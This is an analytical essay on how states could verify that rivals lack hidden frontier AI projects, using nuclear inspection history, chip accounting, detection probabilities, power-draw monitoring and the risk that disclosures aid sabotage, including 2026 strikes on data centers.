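A government can prove that it has a powerful AI model by letting outsiders use it for an afternoon, but it has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. If it shows outsiders a weak model, a rival can still suspect that a stronger one is running elsewhere. To rule that out, the rival would have to check every place where such a model could be.

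Nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declaration is correct, meaning everything in it is true, and whether it is complete, meaning it leaves nothing out. If a country declares ten data centers, inspectors can determine whether the declaration is correct by visiting all ten, but those visits won't show whether there is an eleventh.

Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked whether what states declared was correct. Then its inspectors found a large secret nuclear program in Iraq, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In the 1990s, Iraq and South Africa both tried to convince the world, truthfully, that they had given up secret weapons, but only South Africa succeeded.

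### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles and nuclear material, and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared part of its arsenal and hid the rest. It worried that inspectors would find what it had hidden, so in the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of the hidden arsenal with no inspectors present, keeping few records. Iraq admitted this in March 1992.

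By then much of the proof was gone along with the weapons. Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments and count them, but they could not measure how much liquid someone had poured into the ground.

Iraq also kept lying. Until July 1995 it denied ever having made biological weapons. It dropped the denial after inspectors found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel told UN inspectors that he had ordered all the weapons destroyed. This was essentially true, but Iraq had already submitted several "full, final and complete" disclosures that turned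 out to be false.

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. Iraq gave them a declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it recycled. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said that Iraq could not account for about 6,500 chemical bombs and had no convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. He later warned that missing paperwork did not prove that the weapons existed. His teams carried out more than 700 inspections and found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

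The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Saddam told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do. He therefore wanted the Americans to believe the weapons were gone and the Iranians to suspect he still had them, but both would see the same inspection results.

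Fear inside the regime made the gaps worse. Members of the biological weapons team later told investigators that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too frightened to say so. Inspectors could not distinguish their silence from an attempt to hide anthrax that still existed.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the program dismantled, and the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that did not mention the bombs. Some governments suspected it was withholding uranium. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and opened the former weapons sites to inspectors.

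The inspectors could calculate how much bomb material there could be, so they did not have to search the whole country for a seventh or eighth bomb. All the uranium-235 that goes into an enrichment plant has to come out in either the enriched product or the waste. If 1,000 kilograms went in and 600 are in the waste, 400 must be in the product. If the state can show 398 of those kilograms, with a measurement error of five, it is not hiding enough for a bomb, which needs 50.

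South Africa had kept the plant's operating records and handed them over. IAEA staff compared more than a decade of production with the uranium in storage. The figures did not fully match at first, and the inspectors needed more records and measurements to resolve the differences. They also interviewed former staff, examined leftover bomb parts and watched workers fill in the shafts for a planned nuclear test. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

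The evidence had flaws. South Africa had destroyed its bomb designs before the inspectors arrived, and it had concealed the purpose of the uranium for well over a year. But nobody can make a nuclear bomb from designs alone, and the uranium was accounted for. De Klerk's government also had no enemy that it wanted to keep in doubt about its weapons. Cuban troops had left Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation.

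Political motives mattered, but the difference in physical evidence mattered at least as much, as Iraq's nuclear program shows. The same distrusted regime made the declarations, but the IAEA could track uranium and large equipment, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still make weapons-grade material. Inspectors tried to track anthrax in a similar way, through imported growth medium, but Iraq could not account for many tonnes of the medium, so they could not rule out a large hidden stock.

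### How much a clean search proves

Failing to find a dangerous capability is evidence that it does not exist if the search would probably have found it had it existed. The more likely the search was to find it, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has a hidden AI project, and that its monitoring would find such a project half the time. Out of 100 countries in the rival's position, 40 would have a project and the monitoring would find 20 of them. It would find nothing in the other 80, but 20 of those would have a project too. Finding nothing therefore lowers the suspicion only from 40% to 25%. If the monitoring found 80% of projects, it would miss only eight, and the suspicion would fall to 8 in 68, or about 12%. For a starting suspicion *p* and a detection chance *d*, the suspicion after a clean search is

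*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

A government with a trigger belief of 20% would still attack after the weaker search but not after the stronger one. In this example, a clean result prevents the attack only if the detection chance is at least 62.5%. If the government feared a much larger loss and had a trigger belief of 2%, the detection chance would have to be at least about 97%.

The calculation assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one harmless country in five, only 48 of the 60 would get a clean result, and the weaker search would leave the suspicion at 29% instead of 25%.

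It also assumes that both sides agree on the odds of detection. Suppose the accused state thinks inspectors would catch a hidden project 80% of the time, and its rival thinks 30%. After a clean inspection, the state will believe it has proved its innocence, but the rival's suspicion will have fallen only from 40% to 32%. In Iraq, American officials thought the regime was so good at hiding things that hundreds of clean inspections barely changed their minds. They were also very suspicious to begin with. If suspicion starts at 80%, a clean result still leaves it at 44%, even when the search would catch four hidden projects in five.

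A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. More satellite passes probably won't reveal a bunker that satellites could not see on the first pass. But if two independent searches would each detect a hidden capability half the time, and both find nothing, an initial suspicion of 40% falls to 14%.

Governments then have to decide how much remaining doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in 1963 while negotiating a nuclear test ban. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments, not results from seismology. If a secret test looked like any of 50 small earthquakes, for example, three random inspections would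 have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Both chances are low, although inspectors would pick the most suspicious events rather than choose at random. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

### Weak models and missing models

A state that lets outsiders test its best declared AI model provides evidence that its declaration is correct, though tests can understate what a model can do. Even better tests would not show that the declaration is complete, because testers can only test the models they are given.

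It is already difficult for one company to prove that it has shown an evaluator all its models, though its staff can present the internal models as well as the public ones, and employees who know of others might speak up. A government would have to vouch for every company in the country and for its own military and intelligence services, and it might not know about all of the companies' models.

A rival therefore needs something like the uranium balance, a physical quantity that limits how strong a hidden model could be. The best candidate is computing power, because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which have to be obtained, housed and powered.

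### Counting chips

New chips are easier to account for than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. An agreement could track each new chip from the factory, so inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement began.

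The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers covered only 15% of the total.

Smuggling makes the count less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.) The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Most of these chips may be used for ordinary commercial work. But if China declared only its legal chips, the declaration would be badly incomplete, even if every entry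 was accurate. Declaring the smuggled chips would mean admitting to the smuggling, so even a government with no secret AI project might leave them out.

The count could be much better under an agreement. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A, in which China and the United States inspect each other's data centers. The governments in the scenario use sales records to track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed to the scenario. This figure is consistent with Epoch's lower one, since Epoch had only public information and no government's help.

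A comment under *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, quotes the group's estimate of what China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both countries acted competently, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter puts the middle estimate at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply says the estimate does not yet account for the chance of later discovery.

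The breakout calculation helps show what such numbers mean. The table below uses the same invented threshold run of 10²⁸ operations and the same chip speed as the earlier example.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for the threshold run | If algorithms become ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79 years | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |
| 660,000 (middle estimate of smuggled chips) | 14 months | 6 weeks |
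| 1.5 million (middle estimate in Plan A) | 6 months | 3 weeks |

So even if algorithms improved a great deal, a rival could feel fairly safe if it had ruled out hidden projects with more than 10,000 chips, but not if it was unable to account for a million chips.

The AI Futures Project is less worried about its hidden 1.5%. It thinks such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because a program needs computing power for experiments as well as for one big training run. In *Plan A*, the group's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, AI systems would take six times as long to improve themselves to superintelligence, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long. The estimate also assumes that the agreement restricts progress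 in algorithms, since hidden projects could copy any discovery made in the open. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

### Finding hidden sites

If the chip count is incomplete, inspectors must look for the missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how this gets harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

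An automatic classifier of satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

Deliberate concealment is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Electricity records might reveal such a site, unless it had its own supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. Even if records did show a large, steady load, it could come from a cryptocurrency mine instead of AI. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

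*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a 100,000-chip training run on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would rarely detect the heat. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips in 2024, a fault interrupted the run about once every three hours, and many such faults need a technician to unplug and clean a part by hand. Building the site would also attract attention, because perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and their movements are trackable. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary factory.

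Suppliers are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a data center needs many specialized components besides chips, so the suppliers' documents could reveal a site that satellites had missed.

The workers may be the hardest part of a secret project to hide. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it, independently of the others, a project with 1,000 workers has a 37% chance of staying secret, and one with 5,000 has a chance below 1%. But real workers don't decide independently, and in a police state nearly all of them may be too frightened to talk. Kamel's case also shows that a witness who says there is nothing to find may not be believed.

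### Training hidden inside a declared data center

A state may not need a secret site if it can do secret work at a declared one. A data center that serves customers could use some of its chips to train a new model. Inspectors could try to detect this with a power meter outside the chips, which would not expose the company's data.

Two papers from October 2026 reach different conclusions about how well power readings can rule out hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how much extra work a cheating operator could hide from such readings. In tests on Nvidia chips, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, and in the worst case the readings could not rule out 116%. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and compare the results, the most that could go undetected fell to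 5.9% under the strictest conditions. In a fleet of 600,000 chips, that would still be the work of about 35,000 chips.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a detector that recognizes training from power use instead of measuring total computation. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The detector caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise the researchers found was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model.

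These findings are compatible because a power meter is poor at measuring the amount of computation but good at recognizing a particular kind. If a rival with a 40% suspicion accepted that the detector missed only one hidden run in seven, a clean result would lower the suspicion to about 9%. That would be enough for a trigger belief of 20%, but only for training at that data center. It would not rule out training at sites without a meter, or methods that lack this rhythm.

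### What a chip count cannot limit

A limit based on chips weakens as algorithms improve, even if the chip count stays perfect. The last column of the table shows how large this effect is. South Africa's uranium balance did not have this problem, because a given amount of uranium could not become more dangerous after the inspectors left.

A state could also spread training over many small sites that satellites cannot recognize. This is getting easier as developers learn to train models over slower connections. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of separate installations, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians would report the network. That seems right at that size, but if better algorithms allowed a smaller one, fewer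 people would know about it.

A chip count is even less able to detect a stolen model, because the model was trained on the victim's chips. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China had growing reasons to steal American models as well as algorithms and practical know-how. One reason was that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for testing, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies as researchers. A chip count can therefore put an upper limit on how widely a state could use a stolen model, but it can't show whether the state has one.

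Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. CNAS (2026) warned in June that this gets around protections against theft because it does not require stealing the model itself. It also generates the training material on the victim's data centers, which frees the copier's own chips for other work.

### Arnold's observability problems

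*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) criticizes MAIM by describing four difficulties like these. The first is that chips, computing power and data centers may be poor measures of progress, because algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less than comparable American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

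A breakthrough might happen so quickly that a rival would not understand it until afterwards, and a government that feared this might attack early instead of waiting for better information. The work is also spread over many laboratories and sites. At least a dozen American companies were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote, and he thought that Chinese companies, with their close ties to the state, would be harder to infiltrate.

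The last problem is that states would have to watch each other largely by spying. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

Arnold expects these problems to cause errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence. Or it might miss an important new model design.

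Hendrycks and Khoja replied to him by name, with the same answer they gave the RAND critics, that any race to superintelligence would have these problems with or without MAIM. They add that states will not build verification systems without a strong reason, and that a deterrent that depends on visibility would give them one. They also call early work on verification promising.

The reply is a fair defense of MAIM against the alternative of an unregulated race, but it does not answer Arnold's question of whether states could see well enough for MAIM to work. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a system based on sabotage threats is stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects. They think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

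Quantitative work since then partly solves the first problem. Chips are a poor measure of a program's progress, as Arnold says, but they can still limit how far a hidden program could get. DeepSeek's surprise is consistent with this, since R1 matched existing models and did not go far beyond them. The limit helps a state with few chips show that it lacks a dangerous capability, but it helps the United States much less. American companies openly have enough chips for almost any threshold, so Beijing would need to know what the companies are using them for.

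Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, to avoid sabotage. This is the reverse of Saddam's problem with Iran, but it damages reassurance in the same way. A country that is behind and says so will sound the same as one that is pretending, so its rival will want evidence that a pretender could not produce, such as sales records that match the chips in its data centers.

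## When disclosure tells an attacker what and when to strike

Sales records that match the chips in a country's data centers are good evidence that the country has no hidden project. But a rival has to learn where the chips are to check the match. If the rival remains suspicious, or becomes suspicious again later, it can use the same information to plan an attack.

The targeting value of a piece of information is how much it raises *s*, the attacker's chance of success in the rule for deciding to attack. A disclosure that raises *s* from 50% to 60% has a targeting value of ten percentage points. Targeting value depends on what the attacker already knows, so the address of a huge building that anyone can find on a satellite map has almost none, even if the building is vital.

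A disclosure's targeting value can also be negative. If a state shows that it has plenty of spare capacity elsewhere, a rival may conclude that sabotage would achieve little, so states have good reason to volunteer such information. Disclosure is difficult when the same information would both reassure a rival and help it attack.

### Six kinds of disclosure

| What the state discloses | Effect on the rival's fear | Effect on the rival's chance of success |
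|---|---|---|
| Capability level, such as test results | Reduces it if the models tested really are the best ones | Very small |
| Total resources, such as the number of chips | Reduces it a lot if the total is low | Small |
| Location of sites | Reduces it only if the list is complete | Large for unknown sites, tiny for famous ones |
| Internal dependencies, meaning what the program cannot work without | Hardly reduces it | Very large |
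| People, by name and role | Hardly reduces it | Large |
| Timing | Depends on how close the program is | Shows when an attack would have to come |

Test results are the safest of these disclosures. A time horizon of 27 hours gives some indication of how far a program is from the threshold without revealing anything about its buildings, although it may show an attacker which company matters most. A total chip count is nearly as safe to disclose, and it is very reassuring when a country has few chips.

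Disclosing internal dependencies, by contrast, would help a saboteur learn which site or system a program could not replace, but would give a worried government little idea of how near the program is to AGI. Dependence on imports is an exception. If a program would stall without foreign chips, its rivals may feel safer knowing they could cut off the supply instead of attacking.

A small research staff is reassuring, and inspectors can learn a lot from private interviews. A list of the researchers' names and roles adds little, and it helps a rival that wants to recruit, threaten or kill them.

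The kinds are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. A government can announce that it has 60,000 chips without giving an address, but inspectors cannot confirm the total without going to where the chips are. So a state often has to reveal locations to prove even the safer claims.

### When disclosure prevents an attack

In the earlier example, attacking cost 10, the feared loss was 100 and sabotage worked half the time, so the trigger belief was 20%. A rival that sees a 30% chance that a program is dangerous will therefore attack. Suppose the accused state discloses enough to lower that estimate to 15%. Whether this prevents the attack depends on how much the disclosure also raises *s*, the chance that sabotage works.

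| Chance of success after the disclosure | Trigger belief | Does an attack pay at 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | No |
| 60% | about 17% | No |
| 67% | 15% | Break-even |
| 95% | about 10.5% | Yes |

In the last row, the disclosure harms the accused state. The rival would have attacked anyway, but its attack had a 50% chance of success before the disclosure and is now almost certain to succeed.

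A disclosure can even cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If suspicion starts at 18%, just below the trigger, the rival holds back. If a disclosure then reduces suspicion to 12% but raises *s* to 95%, the trigger falls below 12% and the rival attacks, even though it now considers the program less dangerous.

A state whose program is well hidden has the most to lose from disclosure. With these numbers, if sabotage had only a 10% chance of working (*s*), an attack would never be worthwhile, even if the rival was certain of the danger. If disclosure raised *s* to 90%, the rival would have reason to attack once it thought the danger was about 11% likely. A state whose program is already easy to hit has much less to lose, because *s* cannot go above 100%.

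Good information can also lower the cost of an attack, perhaps because the attacker needs to hit one site instead of ten, or can stay covert. If the cost fell from 10 to 8, even an *s* of 60% would give a trigger belief of about 13%, so an attack would be worthwhile at a belief of 15%. Mueller warns in the RAND collection that although transparency may reduce a rival's suspicion and hostility, it also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack.

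### Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the rarity of arms control

Arms races are expensive, and both sides could save money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they don't because inspections thorough enough to prove a state isn't cheating would also reveal too much to the other side. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove it wasn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

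In their model, one state might arm and the other decides whether to attack, build weapons of its own or offer a deal. For a deal to last, monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. If we leave out the lower value that the model gives to future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

*r* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λg* − *k*.

Here *r* is the reward a state would lose if the deal collapsed, *λ* the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, *g* the gain from success, and *k* the cost of trying. Suppose *r* is 20, *λ* is 20%, *g* is 60 and *k* is 2. Cheating then brings an average gain of 0.2 × 60 − 2 = 10. The state loses the reward if the effort either succeeds or is caught, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × *τ* × 20 = 4 + 16*τ*. For that loss to be at least as large as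 the gain, *τ* must be at least 37.5%.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal. If that limit is 60%, the two states can settle on any level between 37.5% and 60%. If it is 30%, no deal is possible, although both would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this upper limit, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The limit matters for AI because MAIM's supporters think the gain from secretly building superintelligence would be enormous. Monitoring would have to be nearly perfect to deter that, so the agreement would depend almost entirely on how much the monitoring gave away.

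The treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. They failed to limit armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified the limits. Britain did not want inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

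### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

The UN inspections in Iraq during the 1990s are the best-documented case of a government using arms inspections against the inspected state. The United States was trying to disarm Saddam Hussein and overthrow him at the same time. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The sites that inspectors most needed to see also protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Organization was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and guarding him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the targets included buildings used by that organization.

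In recordings that American forces captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly saw Iraq's refusals of such requests as proof that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman draw on Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the common view that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether Iraq had these weapons. Saddam told his interrogator otherwise, but recordings from the time are better evidence than a prisoner's later account.

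Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. They cite the Iraq Survey Group, which did settle the question, as evidence that inspections could have done so. But the group worked under occupation after the regime had fallen, and no government could offer such access while staying in power. Overthrowing Saddam had also been official American policy since 1998, so a clean report might not have prevented the war.

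An AI program would face a similar problem. The people who protect a laboratory from foreign spies know where its secrets are and how to reach them. They would also know about any hidden project, so inspectors would have good reason to question them.

### Iran and the international inspectors

The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors close access to Iran's enrichment plants but no easy access to its military bases, where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think this limit, which critics called a loophole, may have made the deal possible, because inspectors on those bases could have gathered information useful to an attacker. They cite Austin Long's 2015 newspaper article "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

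On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel and helping to bring about the attack. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, denied that the agency's report had justified an attack and said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

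Nothing public shows that inspectors gave Israel targets, and Israel had other ways to find them. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. The American, British and French leaders revealed the one at Fordow in 2009, after their intelligence services had found it. In 2007 the UN Security Council named two leading nuclear scientists in a sanctions list. Assassins killed one of them, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020, and Israel killed the other, Fereydoon Abbasi, in June 2025. Israeli agents also stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

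The inspectors' published reports may still have helped Israel in two ways. They identified the plants enriching uranium to 60%, including a pilot plant at Natanz that Israel destroyed on the first day. Israel almost certainly knew this already, but the reports would have confirmed it. They also gave the size of the 60% stock, which the IAEA put at 408.6 kilograms in May 2025. At 42 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for nine, the number that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave when he announced the attack. The accuracy of the inspections probably did more to increase fear of Iran's program than to make the program easier to hit.

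The May report and the board's decision do not seem to have determined the date of the strike. Netanyahu said he had ordered the preparations in November 2024, long before either.

After Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025, inspectors could no longer say where its 60% enriched uranium was, so the attack had deprived the attackers of some of their best information. Keeping inspectors out of the bombed enrichment plants didn't protect Iran either. The United States went to war with it again in early 2026. A state that shuts out inspectors gives up the reassurance they provide, but its enemies can still watch it with spies and satellites.

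### Why the superpowers could reveal where their missiles were

The strongest evidence that disclosure isn't always too dangerous comes from the Cold War. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their missile silos, which are among the most tempting targets in any war.

They could accept the risk of doing this partly because satellites had already found the silos, and partly because they kept other forces whose positions they did not reveal. The treaty required them to declare their missile submarines but not where the submarines patrolled. They declared the bases of their mobile missiles, but once a missile left its base in a crisis, it could be almost anywhere in a very large area.

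Large numbers also helped nuclear states tolerate openness about their missiles. If a country has 1,000 silos and an attacker destroys 90% of them, it still has 100 missiles, enough to devastate the attacker. If a country has ten large AI data centers and loses nine, it may still be able to answer customers' questions, but it cannot finish a training run that needed most of the ten. A saboteur can also gain a great deal from a delay, whereas a nuclear attacker had to destroy nearly the whole arsenal at once. An AI program could tolerate the same openness only if it could withstand losing what it had revealed.

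Coe and Vaynman also explain these agreements. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced a deal in 1972 because satellites could verify it without inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were small and mobile. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it did not want Soviet officials in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much less access, and both governments decided the risk was acceptable.

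This shows that states can reduce the danger by designing inspections carefully. It supports the theory less strongly, because the Soviet leadership had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted better relations and had stopped believing the military's warnings about inspectors. It may have judged the risk acceptable because it already wanted the treaty.

### Why AI is especially hard to inspect

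Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the conflict between transparency and security worst. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties: how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, they will see many other secrets during the inspection.

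They applied this to 24 technologies and found four patterns.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and many aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: close inspections needed, but states can accept them | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

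They call the last combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and in the RAND collection they place AI in it. The same AI system can plan deliveries for a supermarket or supplies for an army. They therefore reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's army, but an inspector who examined an AI model closely enough to verify its use would probably see its algorithms, its training data and how the country deploys it.

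This is convincing for any agreement about how states use AI. But a rival that fears superintelligence will fear it even if a purely commercial company builds it, so reassurance about AGI depends on what the rival can learn about how capable the program is or could soon become. It can count chips, which in large data centers are more like warships than software. Finding out what the chips are running falls in the dead zone.

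Vaynman and Volpe may also underestimate the danger of disclosure in the situation MAIM describes. In their 2025 chapter, they assume that the major powers will reach each stage of AI at about the same time and that none will gain a decisive lead. States that shared this view would have little reason to attack each other, and would worry mainly that inspectors might steal their secrets. A state whose rival expected it to gain a decisive lead would also have to worry about sabotage.

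One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware and isolated networks. This could protect ordinary data centers from an enemy that wanted to hit only military ones. But the same separation would show that enemy where the military systems were, and it would not reassure a government that feared the commercial laboratories most.

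### What a declaration adds to what satellites see

A frontier data center is very hard to hide. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes sites that draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed, known addresses, which lets a rival locate, measure and damage a country's AI capability. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls such sites costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, because a loss of power or cooling can shut down a large cluster. Protection is expensive and may not work against repeated attacks by cheap drones.

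A blurred map does little to protect such a site, as Iran showed in April 2026. Its Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi in a video (The Next Web, 2026). The video cut from a blurred satellite image of the desert to sharp pictures of the buildings, with a message that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google".

By then Iran had already attacked data centers. On 1 March its drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain with a strike nearby, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Uptime Institute judged this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran later claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai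 too, but that attack is unconfirmed. Dubai's media office at first called the claim "fake news", as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* reported.

In October Ukraine attacked five Russian data centers, after Russia struck data centers in Ukraine. The list below takes its dates from the Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services and derail AI* (2026) and its losses from The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

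| Date in 2026 | Site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain | Long outages; in September Amazon said it could not restore access to data at two of them |
| 8, 9 and 11 October | Yandex data centers in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected customers' cloud data; probable serious damage to AI chips |
| 14 October | Sberbank's data center and AI hub in Balakovo | The bank said little about the damage |
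| 18 October | A data center in St. Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte | The company said little about the damage |

The sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and repairs could take up to six months. Russia probably cannot replace the AI chips quickly because of sanctions and a worldwide shortage. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI plans. But they were not a preventive attack on an AGI program. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, Russia was years behind the United States and China in AI, and the same data centers also ran Russian taxi, payment and online shopping services.

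The attacks show that a country can do lasting damage to a rival's AI infrastructure without a declaration to guide it. Yandex's most valuable equipment, its three supercomputers, was already listed in a public ranking of the world's 500 most powerful, with the one at Sasovo in 19th place. Nobody has shown that Ukraine used the ranking, and it probably didn't need to. An official list of Russia's largest data centers would have helped Ukraine very little in choosing targets.

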